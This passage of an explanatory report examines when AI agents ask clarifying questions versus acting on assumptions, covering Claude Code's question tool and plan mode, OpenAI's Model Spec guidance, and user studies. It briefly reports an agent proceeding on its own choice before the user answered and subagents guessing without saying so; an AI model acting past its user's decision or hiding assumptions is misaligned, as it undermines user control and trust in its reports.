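The checklist did best, but much of its lead comes from the extra detail in its prompts. The raw travel prompt is "Plan a vacation in Europe." The checklist version specifies seven days, two adults, about $2,500, art, walkable cities, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. The difference is larger for code. "Generate code for user input" becomes a request for a Python program that checks whether a string is a palindrome, which no model could have guessed and three short questions might easily miss. The study didn't fix in advance what the replies to the models' questions should include, so the models that asked questions may have had less information to work with. The people who ran the trials also scored them, knowing which prompt had produced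 each answer.

So the experiment mainly shows that models do better when they have the details, but it doesn't show that a checklist is a better way to get those details from someone who hasn't thought of them. Results also varied by model: Claude scored slightly higher with questions (7.38) than with the checklist (7.25), while Grok scored much lower with questions (5.50) than with the checklist (7.38). Ghosh notes that Grok's questions were often relevant but that its final answers sometimes strayed from the task, much as the Apollo lesson ran over its hour.

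The paper's claim about effort is weaker than its claim about quality. Checklist prompts used 29% fewer tokens than raw ones on average, but two very long answers to one raw coding prompt account for about two-fifths of the raw total. If that task is excluded for the two models that gave those answers, the saving is about 10%. Nobody measured how long it takes to think up and type a seven-part travel brief, which is the effort a user would notice.

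A checklist is a set of clarifying questions that the user answers before sending the request. For the council's recycling text, a box labelled "Who will read this?" would collect the same answer as a question from the model, without the wait. A checklist suits an office that writes the same few kinds of document every week. It works less well for unfamiliar tasks, because the person writing a general checklist can't know which details will matter. People also leave things out of long requests. In the photograph study, people could see the picture as they wrote, and their median first prompt was 74 words, but good questions still improved the result.

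*First Ask Then Answer* (Fu and Du, 2025) combines the two methods by having the model write a checklist for each request. The prompt tells the model to think like an expert in the field and to ask for everything important in one message. If someone asks how to manage their diabetes, the model requests recent blood-sugar results, medication, diet, exercise and working hours. A patient might not know that a doctor would want all of these. Fu and Du report scores about 40% higher than with a plain prompt. In the comparison with a prompt that already contained expert-style context, they stress greater consistency, with 8% less variation between results. Writing a full request may therefore work about as well as answering questions for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner needs the questions to learn what to include.

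### Open questions, menus and samples

A system can ask "What style would you like?", offer a menu of styles or show a sample of each. An open question allows answers that the system would not have suggested, but the user has to describe the style in words. Menus require only a click, which is one reason coding tools such as Claude Code also use them. With samples, the user can choose a style without knowing what a term such as "art deco" means.

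*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets users answer questions by choosing from sample images. If someone asks for "an app icon for hiking", the system asks what the main element should be and shows icons with a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. After each choice, it adds the answer to an editable list of requirements and picks another question. It picks questions by multiplying uncertainty by importance, much as in the rabbit example. It keeps the image generator's other settings fixed so that the samples differ mainly in the feature the user is choosing.

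In the experiment, 128 people each received a general task, such as a logo, a poster or a dream bedroom, and came up with their own idea for it. Half used the picture menus and half wrote and rewrote prompts, for up to 15 minutes. Menu users rated the fit between their idea and the result about 20% higher (21.8 against 18.2, out of 28). They generated an average of 4.9 images to reach one they liked, compared with 8.1 for prompt writers. That count excludes the sample images in the menus, and menu users must have looked at dozens of those, since they answered between ten and eleven questions each. Even so, the two groups reported no significant difference in workload. Menu users found only 53% of the questions useful.

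The system also rewrites the user's prompt, which could account for part of the benefit. In separate tests with simulated users on professional design tasks, Wen and colleagues measured how closely the images resembled the intended design:

| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.47 |
| Automatic rewriting, no questions | 0.51 |
| Questions a language model chose freely | 0.60 |
| Questions chosen by the formula | 0.61 |

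The margins of error are wide, but asking appears to matter much more than rewriting, and the formula for choosing questions adds almost nothing.

None of these studies compares open questions, menus and samples on the same task, so any ranking is partly guesswork. Open questions probably suit people who have a clear picture in mind. After training, the photograph assistant asked fewer yes/no questions and got longer, less hesitant answers from people who could see exactly what they were describing. For people who can't yet say what they want, the evidence is better for samples. One participant in Wen and colleagues' study only realised that lighting mattered to them when they saw the options. Among people writing their own prompts, regular users of image generators tended to be more satisfied than those who rarely used them, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the picture menus.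 The study was too small to establish that difference, but it would fit with the menus making up for missing vocabulary.

Whole drafts can also serve as samples. *A collaborative approach to image generation* (Tennenholtz and Boutilier, 2025) describes PASTA, a Google Research system that refines images over several rounds as it learns what a particular user likes. Choosing between drafts works well for settling matters of taste but poorly for supplying something that is missing altogether. A user who wants a dog in the picture but hasn't mentioned it could go through many drafts without seeing one. APPO's researchers acknowledge that their system, which infers prompt changes from the images a user prefers, struggles when the original prompt omits a key element such as the main object.

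Offering samples is harder with text because four drafts take much longer to compare than four icons. Four opening sentences or outlines might be a reasonable substitute, though none of these experiments tried them.

### How the options narrow the result

The four hiking icons are all sensible but fairly obvious. Someone who might have thought of a muddy dog or a flask of tea may instead accept the mountain they are shown because it is good enough. Wen and colleagues' system always offered "Other", but people chose it for only 4.6% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 participants never used it. The researchers suggest that either the options covered what people wanted or typing an alternative was too much trouble. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but a few participants said they felt constrained.

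One participant's prompts for a bedroom image show how hard it is to tell whether someone discovered a preference or had it suggested to them. The first prompt, at 21 words, asked for a large, light room with a fireplace, a four-poster bed and big windows. Six rounds later, the prompt was 160 words long and included pastel murals, pop art, glossy white plastic furniture and strip lighting under the bed. Wen and colleagues say the participant discovered preferences by comparing images. That may be right, but the prompt may also have grown because the participant had to choose details such as a furniture material and couldn't answer "I don't care." Several participants wanted to skip questions or go back.

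*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses researcher Max Kreminski's phrase "dearth of the author" for generated work that contains many decisions but few of the user's own. The paper argues that clarifying questions return some of those decisions to the user. An open question returns more of them than a menu, which lets people choose only among the model's ideas. But Tix and Binsted's documents show that answers can also narrow the result if the model treats them as the whole content and adds nothing of its own.

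A direct test would give many people the same brief, with and without menus, and compare how varied their finished designs are. Wen and colleagues asked people how well the result matched their own idea, which would not reveal the menu's influence if the menu had changed that idea. They recommend methods that encourage wider exploration when the aim is to find something unexpected.

A tool could also ask for the user's own idea before showing any options. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) describes a tool for gathering design briefs that can combine free text with options, though it doesn't ask for the client's idea first. One version generates multiple-choice options from the client's earlier answers and also lets the client type a different answer. For free-text questions, it asks a follow-up only if the client has written fewer than 60 characters. Length is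 a crude measure of completeness, since "Same green as our vans" is only 22 characters long but identifies the exact colour.

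## How Claude Code asks its users, and how often

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often asks clarifying questions as menus. It can call a tool named AskUserQuestion at any point to pause its work and open a dialog with the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent does this when a task has several valid approaches. For example, if someone wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app, the agent might ask which phones the app has to run on.

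Each call can contain one to four questions, each with two to four options. The user picks an option or types a different answer. Developers building their own products on the same software can also have the agent attach a mock-up to each option, which helps with choices such as page layouts and colour schemes.

Claude Code also shows permission prompts, which let the user approve or reject a particular action, such as deleting a file. These appear after the agent has chosen an action, whereas the answer to a clarifying question helps it choose one.

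### Plan mode

The questions are especially common in plan mode, where the agent explores a project before changing anything. The user turns it on by pressing a key combination or typing "/plan" before a request. The agent reads files, runs commands to see how the project works, asks about what it can't settle alone and writes a plan. In most sessions, Anthropic's software blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can also rewrite parts of the plan, or tell the agent what to change and have it keep planning.

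Plan mode combines clarifying questions with stated assumptions. Suppose a user wants a program that exports customer records. The agent might ask whether to produce a spreadsheet or a PDF, then state in the plan that it will leave out closed accounts. If the user needs those accounts, correcting one line of the plan is much easier than correcting the finished program.

People seem to read the plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Most permission prompts concern routine commands, so a low rejection rate is partly to be expected. The figure for plans presumably includes users who wanted to change a single detail, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one. Even so, the 39% rejection rate suggests that plans often contain something the user wants to change, and that many users notice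 it in time.

But the agent can't always ask when a question comes up. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and can't use AskUserQuestion. Baumann and colleagues found such delegation in 48% of the Claude Code sessions they collected. The main agent receives only the subagent's final result, so if the subagent guesses without saying so, the main agent can't tell the user.

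### Two designs that failed

Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who built the question tool, describes its history in Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026). Claude could already ask questions in ordinary text, but the team felt that answering them took too long. The team was trying to reduce this time, which the value-of-information rule weighs against the benefit of asking.

The first design added a list of questions to the tool that Claude uses to present a finished plan. This confused the model, because it had to present a plan and ask questions about it at the same time. If the user's answers contradicted the plan, it was unclear whether Claude should present a second one. Questions whose answers affect the plan therefore have to come before it.

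In the second design, Claude was told to write its questions in a special text format, such as bullet points with the alternatives in brackets, which the software would turn into a menu. Claude usually managed this, but it sometimes added extra sentences, left out options or dropped the format, and the software might then be unable to build the menu.

The third design was a separate tool that gave the software questions and options in a predictable structure and paused the agent until the user answered. The team prompted Claude to use it particularly in plan mode.

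Shihipar reports that the tool's output worked well, but he gives no measurements. In July 2026 he told the programmer Simon Willison, in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that such a tool is hard to evaluate and partly a matter of preference. The team had relied mostly on the experience of Anthropic's staff. Outside users disagree about the menus. On the forum Hacker News, one developer said he regularly tells Claude to use them because they are easier than questions in plain text. Another called them the most annoying thing in Claude Code and wanted to turn them off.

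### How often it asks, and why

The main figures on how often Claude Code asks come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interactive sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

That factor of two compares hard tasks with easy ones. The researchers also found that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it, and that its questions increased faster than interruptions as tasks became more complex. Their discussion of this result doesn't give a ratio.

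They then took a sample of 500,000 completed turns and had Claude group the reasons why it had stopped. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords, keys or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before taking an action | 11% |

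Only about half of these stops (48%) were to offer a choice or clarify a request. This limits the argument that an agent should act on an assumption and accept correction later. An agent can assume that the user wants a spreadsheet, but it would still have to stop for many of the other reasons, because it can't assume a password and shouldn't assume that it has approval.

The researchers grouped 500,000 human interruptions in the same way. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrected something. Claude probably should have asked first in some of these cases, but the category also includes mistakes that no question would have prevented. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People changed the requirements in only 5%.

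Baumann and colleagues, whose data come mostly from Claude Code, write that coding agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification". This and Anthropic's finding can both be true, although they sound like opposites. People interrupted 4.5% of turns, so an agent that asked a question in 6% of turns would ask more often than people interrupted it, but still rarely. The sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data also come from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, and who may differ from Anthropic's wider group of users.

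### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some of the change may just come from people learning that they could change that setting.

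The most experienced users in this comparison were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. The figures therefore compare occasional users with very heavy ones, as well as beginners with experienced users, and they don't show that an ordinary user would change in the same way.

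Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts suggests that people soon stop thinking about a prompt they see dozens of times a day.

### Did the questions help?

Anthropic counted Claude's questions but didn't measure whether the answers improved the work. The researchers say Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, but they take the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some ability to judge its own uncertainty.

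Plan mode offers another explanation, which the researchers also mention. Suppose that Claude asks questions in 4% of ordinary sessions and 20% of plan-mode sessions, however difficult the task is. If people use plan mode for 5% of simple tasks and 40% of complex ones, the overall rates are:

*simple tasks: 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%*

*complex tasks: 0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 20% = 10.4%*

In this invented example, Claude asks more than twice as often on complex tasks because users saw that those tasks were hard and turned on plan mode, not because Claude is any better at recognising when it is unsure. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare how often Claude asks on simple and complex tasks, first within plan mode and then outside it.

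Claude itself judged how complex each goal was and why each pause happened, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check. If Claude tends to describe its own pauses generously, for instance by recording a needless question as a choice between approaches, the table would not show it. The large sample doesn't help, because the same bias would affect all 500,000 turns.

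Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and uses evidence such as passing tests to judge whether people achieved what they wanted, but it does not measure how Claude's questions affected success. Comparing sessions with and without questions would be misleading, because Claude asks more on complex tasks, which are presumably more likely to fail anyway. A fair test would turn the question tool off in a random half of similar sessions and compare the results.

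The later study gives some idea of which questions are worth asking. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. An agent that asks what an export should contain is therefore asking about something users usually decide. Many users would rather the agent chose the software library itself, and a beginner may have no basis for choosing one.

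### The question that answered itself

In July 2026, users complained that Claude Code had started to answer its own questions. One developer described the problem on 9 July in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026). Claude had offered him a choice of approaches, then picked one and began the work while he was still thinking. This happened three times before he found the cause, a new 60-second limit on questions, which he considered too short.

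nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* dates the change to 1 July and the first bug report to the next day. Anthropic reversed it about two days after that report, and Anthropic's release note confirms that questions "no longer auto-continue by default". The developer who wrote on 9 July was presumably still using an older version, since the setting he recommended required the corrected one.

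Thariq Shihipar replied to the complaints on Hacker News, took responsibility for the change and apologised. He had added the new limit because people told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He accepted that the limit should have been optional and that Anthropic should have announced it in the changelog. He also said he hadn't designed the question tool as a safety check, but that some users had come to rely on it as one.

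The problem he was trying to solve is real. If a user leaves for three hours and Claude stops after five minutes to wait for an answer, the user comes back to find almost nothing done. The developer whose blog post prompted the discussion said this had happened to him, even though he objected to how Anthropic introduced the limit. But when the user is at the keyboard, waiting another minute does little harm, while a wrong guess creates work that the user has to undo. Another user turned to a second monitor to look up the answer in documentation, and when he looked back, Claude had already moved on.

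A fixed limit is the same for both of these people and for every question, however much harm a wrong guess would do. One commenter suggested separate rules for authorisation, missing information and preferences, which would fit the different reasons for stopping in Anthropic's study.

Shihipar said Anthropic's staff had liked the change. This is a reason to be cautious about the original evidence for the question tool, which also came mostly from staff. People who build a coding agent probably leave it running on long jobs more often than most users do, and so lose more time to unanswered questions.

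Questions now stay open until the user answers them, unless the user sets a limit of one, five or ten minutes. When time runs out, the software submits any options the user has already selected and tells Claude that the user may be away. Claude then uses its own judgement and can ask again later. To avoid cutting off people who are still thinking, the timer pauses while the terminal window is in use, a countdown appears for the last 20 seconds, and pressing any key restarts it. Someone who opens a browser to look up the answer could still miss the countdown.

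### A newer default with fewer questions

The February figures cover late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude Code has changed since then. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and it later extended this to every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of most permission prompts. Anthropic's documentation adds that auto mode encourages the agent to carry on with a task instead of pausing to ask what the user wants, unless the user's instructions explicitly call for questions. Claude Code therefore probably asks less often now than the February figures suggest.

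In February, Anthropic said that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In July, its product manager Cat Wu told Willison that the company also teaches Claude to make good assumptions when people aren't specific. She said that users who have asked for all five parts of a job dislike it when Claude stops after two to ask whether to continue.

People who want more questions can still use plan mode, whose approval screen offers to continue in auto mode. If the user accepts, they will have answered most of the questions before the work begins, and the agent then carries out the plan with few interruptions. This works well if the important choices are visible at the start, but if one emerges only halfway through, the agent is already in auto mode, which discourages it from asking.

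## OpenAI's guidance to state an assumption and carry on

OpenAI, like Anthropic, steers its agents away from asking questions. Since 2025, it has offered developers prompts that tell its models to make a reasonable assumption, state it and keep working. The argument is that a question always takes up the user's time, whereas a wrong assumption does little damage if the agent can change its work later.

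OpenAI sets out its position in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and in its developer guides, which describe how particular models behave by default and suggest prompts that change this. Developers add these prompts to their products out of users' sight, so two products built on the same model may ask very different numbers of questions.

### From asking to stating

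The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours. In a live conversation, the model was to ask rather than guess if a request was "markedly unclear". In the example, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. The good reply asks about shared memories, while the bad one immediately produces a generic card.

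By the October revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the heading had become "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The model should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it is still unsure, it should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, a comparison similar to the value-of-information rule. Unless a mistake would do too much harm or the task is too unclear, it "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what information would improve the result. OpenAI adds that stating an assumption the user can correct is often better than asking a trivial question.

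The examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, unless it remembers which one the user supports |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and shared memories |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication |
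| Translate Python into JavaScript and output only code | Assume the code will run in Node.js and note this in a comment |

OpenAI doesn't explain why the model should guess which Rochester the user means but ask which Giants. The most likely reason is that the Rochester in New York is much larger than the others, while the Giants could easily be the baseball team in San Francisco or the American football team in New York. The pill is different because a confident wrong answer could hurt someone.

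### "Clean up my desktop"

OpenAI's best-known example of a dangerous guess is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The example was already in the version OpenAI (2025) published in February. OpenAI's remedy is for the model to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

Another safe response is to choose an action the user can undo. In another example, a user tells the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. That reply still checks that the user agrees, but in the desktop example the agent might not need to. It could move everything into one new folder and tell the user where it is, so the user can either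 delete the folder or move the files back.

This is a strong argument for acting first. An agent that chooses its guesses carefully can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one, which leaves it little reason to ask.

OpenAI's advice on clarifying questions is a guideline, which developers and users can override, even implicitly, but the duty to minimise irreversible side effects is a root-level rule, which on paper neither can override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company introduced that rule in September 2025, together with a requirement that agents work within a scope the user has agreed to.

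The agreed scope also reduces the number of questions. When a user asks for a business trip to London, OpenAI has the assistant list the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then ask once whether all this is right. OpenAI warns that if the scope is too narrow, the user has to confirm trivial actions and may start confirming everything automatically. That would make the important confirmations less useful, so by this argument, asking fewer trivial questions makes the agent safer as well as faster.

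None of this shows what a model will do with a real desktop. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead.

### Prompts that discourage questions

The Model Spec allows the model to ask questions, but OpenAI's August 2025 tip sheet, *GPT-5 for Coding*, offers developers a prompt that tells it not to ask people to confirm or clarify assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". The model should instead pick the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user after finishing. OpenAI presents this as one way to control how eager an agent is, so the prompt is an option for developers and not a description of GPT-5's normal behaviour.

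"Always" is too strong for any agent that can spend money or delete files. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, OpenAI's full guide to GPT-5 is more careful. It recommends that an agent hand tasks back to the user more readily for payments than for searches, and be more cautious about deleting files than about searching for text.

The same article describes early testing of GPT-5 in Cursor, a code editor, where the model sometimes asked users unnecessary questions. After Cursor gave it more precise information about users' preferences and the editor's undo and reject functions, it interrupted less and began to submit finished changes for review instead of seeking approval first. The Decoder gives no figures, but the change makes sense because a developer can usually judge a ten-line edit faster than a description of one, and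 can reject it with a click. Accurate information about the product also gave the model a better basis for guessing than a general instruction to stop asking would have.

Later guides separate the model's default behaviour from the suggested prompts more clearly. The next table draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2* (late 2026).

| Model | Default behaviour | Suggested prompt |
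|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Efficient, direct and focused on the task | Ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk |
| GPT-6 Astra | Asks for clarification where earlier models would assume | Complete all authorised work first, so that the user approves a concrete result |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May propose a next step and wait for confirmation when intent is unclear | Make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue |

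Although OpenAI's guidance is to state an assumption and carry on, it designed GPT-6 to be a better collaborator, and says this makes the model more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result. The company also warns that the model may stop when the user expects it to keep going. The prompts let developers undo some of this change, but OpenAI publishes no measurements alongside them to show which setting gives people better results.

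For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests limiting stops to four situations:

- The scope of the task has changed significantly.
- Something concrete is blocking the agent.
- There is a decision that the user needs to resolve.
- The next step is irreversible or destructive.

Three of these are fairly easy to recognise, but the third in the list leaves the original problem, because the model must still decide whether a choice belongs to the user. For the council's recycling text, one model might treat the choice of readers as a routine detail and another might treat it as the whole point of the job. OpenAI's guide helps a little by telling developers to specify which decisions need the user's input, but developers can do this only for decisions that come up regularly.

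The GPT-6 prompt has a different weakness. It instructs the model to finish the work before asking, so that deploying a change or publishing a website needs only a final approval. This is sensible if the only open question is whether to publish. But if the agent wrote the whole website for councillors and the user wanted it for households, the final approval comes when correcting the mistake takes the most work.

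### Asking without stopping

A newer option avoids the choice between asking and carrying on. With an asynchronous question, the agent asks the user something and meanwhile does the work that doesn't depend on the reply. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* explains how developers can add this to products built on GPT-6 Astra or later models. In its example, the agent is writing a report and needs to know whether it is for executives or engineers:

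1. The model sends the question to the application, with a label that identifies it.
2. The application shows the question to the user and keeps it open.
3. The model continues to gather facts for the report.
4. When it reaches a step that needs the answer, it calls a second tool that waits for the reply.
5. The application returns the reply under the original label, and the model writes the report for those readers.

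If the user dismisses the question or time runs out, the application should tell the model that there is no answer. The model then decides what to do, and may have to state an assumption and continue.

To illustrate how much time this can save, suppose the agent needs 40 minutes to gather facts and 20 to write, and the user takes 30 minutes to notice the question.

| Approach | Report ready after |
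|---|---|
| Ask and wait | 90 minutes |
| Ask and gather facts meanwhile | 60 minutes |
| Assume the right readers | 60 minutes |
| Assume the wrong readers, then rewrite | 80 minutes, plus the time the user takes to notice |

Here the asynchronous question is as fast as a correct guess and carries no risk of writing for the wrong people. But the time saved depends on how much of the work can be done without the answer. Executives may want costs and deadlines, while engineers want test results. If only 10 of the 40 minutes of research would be the same for both, the agent has to wait another 20 minutes for the answer and finishes after 80. If it mistakenly gathers everything for executives in the meantime, it has made a silent assumption while appearing to ask.

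OpenAI has been adding these questions to its coding agent, Codex. Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, describes a test version from September. Codex shows a count of waiting questions, which the user can open at any time. The user can pick a suggested answer, type another, skip the question, or leave a half-written answer and come back to it. Vaughan gives the example of an agent that is reorganising code and needs to know whether a renamed item must still work with older programs. He argues that without this feature, the agent has to stop the whole job or leave a note in a file that the user may not read in time.

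The design makes it easier to leave Codex running, but it saves the agent's time more than the user's attention. Someone who is busy with something else still has to notice the question, remember what the job was and make a decision.

### What an interruption costs

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email and could add the meetings it mentioned to their calendar. LookOut estimated how likely the person was to want this. It did nothing if the probability was low, went ahead if it was high, and asked if it was in between. Horvitz's principles include considering the person's attention when timing a service and minimising the harm from poor guesses. By his reasoning, when mistakes are easier to undo, acting is worthwhile at a lower probability, so the program should ask in fewer cases.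 Cursor got essentially this effect when it told GPT-5 about its undo function.

The timing of an interruption also matters. In *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems*, Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan (2006) gave 50 people a second task either during their main task or between tasks. When interrupted during the main task, people took 3% to 27% longer to complete it, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. Programmers seem particularly vulnerable. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that developers spend significant time rebuilding their train of thought after each interruption, which leads to more errors and frustration.

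Pu and colleagues tested proactive programming assistants, which offer help before the user requests it. Each of their 18 participants used three versions. The first responded only to requests. The second also started conversations and edited code on its own, usually at natural breaks in the person's work. Participants understood its messages faster than the first version's replies, but it disrupted their work and they found it hard to tell what it was doing. The third version was equally proactive but used a separate cursor to show where the AI was working, and attached conversations to particular pieces of code. This significantly reduced the disruption. Some participants still worried that they no longer understood their own program.

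The problem with the second version matters for agents that act on assumptions. These agents save people from answering a question, but people who lose track of what the AI is changing are less likely to catch a wrong guess.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 professional developers who used an assistant called ProAIDE in their ordinary work for five days. ProAIDE, which was built into a JetBrains code editor, offered suggestions about code quality when a request to the AI looked ambiguous, when the developer had just rejected an edit by the AI, and when they had just committed their changes (saved a finished batch of work to the project's history). It intervened 229 times, or about three times per developer per day.

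Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions made after a commit but dismissed 62% of those made mid-task, such as after a rejected edit. They took an average of 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for help they had requested.

Differences other than timing may also have affected these results. A developer who has just rejected an edit may be annoyed with the AI and might dismiss its next suggestion whenever it came, while one who has just committed working code is probably in a better mood. The shorter reading time could also mean that ProAIDE's suggestions were simpler than the answers to developers' own requests. With 15 participants, a few people's habits could shift the figures noticeably.

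ProAIDE also mostly offered advice that people could ignore, whereas an agent may be unable to continue without an answer to its question. Even so, the research supports asking early, or saving questions for a natural break, more than it supports never asking. A question that appears seconds after someone sends a request interrupts very little because they are still thinking about the request, while one that appears 20 minutes later interrupts whatever they have moved on to.

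It does support OpenAI's advice in one respect. People are more willing to look at suggestions at the end of a task, which is when they see a list of assumptions delivered with the finished work. But if they find a mistake in the list, they have to return to a job they thought was done.

### When "adjust later" works

A wrong assumption is cheap if the user notices it and can easily undo it. OpenAI's documents pay close attention to undoing. Noticing matters at least as much, because nobody adjusts something they don't know is wrong. The expected loss from an assumption can be written as:

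*expected loss = P(wrong) × [P(noticed) × repair + P(missed) × harm]*

Suppose an agent compiles a report on a council's recycling costs and assumes that "last year" means the calendar year. There is a 10% chance that the user meant the financial year. If they notice the mistake, getting the agent to fix the report takes 10 minutes of their time. If they don't, the wrong figures go to a meeting and cause 200 minutes of trouble.

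If "January to December" appears in the title, the user might notice a mistake 95% of the time. The expected loss is then 0.1 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200), or about 2 minutes. If the dates appear only in a note on page nine, the user might notice half the time, and the expected loss rises to 0.1 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 200), or 10.5 minutes. If asking a question would take 3 minutes, including the interruption, the agent should assume in the first case and ask in the second, even though the repair is equally easy in both.

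Stating an assumption works well in the Rochester answer because "New York" is in the first line and nothing else depends on it. A picture of a dog in the wrong colour is similar. The Node.js comment is riskier. The developer wanted only code, perhaps because another program would use the output directly. If so, nobody may read the comment until the code fails somewhere else.

Long tasks make assumptions harder to see. An agent may state one in a progress update and then work for another 50 minutes. OpenAI warns developers that these updates collapse when the final answer appears, and suggests telling the model to write an answer that makes sense without them. The agent therefore has to repeat the assumption in its final answer. Agents don't reliably do this, as Claude Code's results without the CONTRA plugin showed.

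Later work can also hide a mistake, as it did for the search agents in DiscoBench. A coding agent that misunderstands who may see customer records could build the database, the search page and the exports around that mistake. It could then take an hour to undo everything built on a decision that might have taken one line to change.

The number of assumptions matters too. If an agent makes 12, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%. Asking 12 questions would be a poor solution, since 11 or 12 of the guesses are usually correct. Listing the assumptions at the top of the result takes the user much less effort. But if people catch only half of the mistakes in such a list, an average of 0.3 wrong assumptions per task will remain, and some of those will matter.

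An agent could reduce that number by sorting its assumptions before it starts. It could ask at once about the customer records, because so much depends on the answer. It could also ask about the dates, but gather the data it needs either way while it waits for a reply. It could choose the chart colours itself, since the user will see them as soon as they open the report.

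## An experiment in which questions made people check less

When an agent acts on an assumption, the user has to notice if the assumption is wrong. If the agent asks first, the user still has to catch its other mistakes, and answering questions may make people less inclined to look for them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used a chatbot for three everyday decisions. Half, the question group, answered two clarifying questions before each reply. The other half, the control group, got replies without questions.

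The decisions came from a pool of six, such as renting a flat, buying a first car or booking a dinner for six. Each had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. In one of them, the participant had to choose a smart lock and arrange for a neighbour to get in and feed the cat:

| Part | Requirement | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | It must come with a keypad | Replace your deadbolt or keep it? |
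| Installation | It must be installed within one week | Fit it yourself or have someone fit it? |
| Access | The neighbour must be able to get in on all 11 days | Leave access on or approve each visit? |

The chatbot asked about two of the three parts, then gave a reply of about 200 words with a paragraph on each. Suppose the participant chose to fit the lock themselves. The correct installation paragraph recommends this and says the job can be done within five days. The faulty one also recommends it, but mentions that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive, which is too late for the participant's deadline.

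Zheng and colleagues had prepared all the paragraphs in advance. Everyone received one correct reply and two that each broke one requirement. For the question group, one fault was in a part the questions had covered and the other was in the part they had not. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the reply, so people could find every fault by comparing the two. Faults had proved hard to find in a pilot with 21 people. Six identified a broken requirement, and only one identified a statement that contradicted the chatbot's sources. The main experiment therefore used only broken requirements.

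After reading a reply, participants either accepted it unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the chatbot.

### Faster reading and more acceptance

The p-value in the last column is the probability of a gap at least this large if the questions had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

| | Control group | Question group | p |
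|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | .003 |
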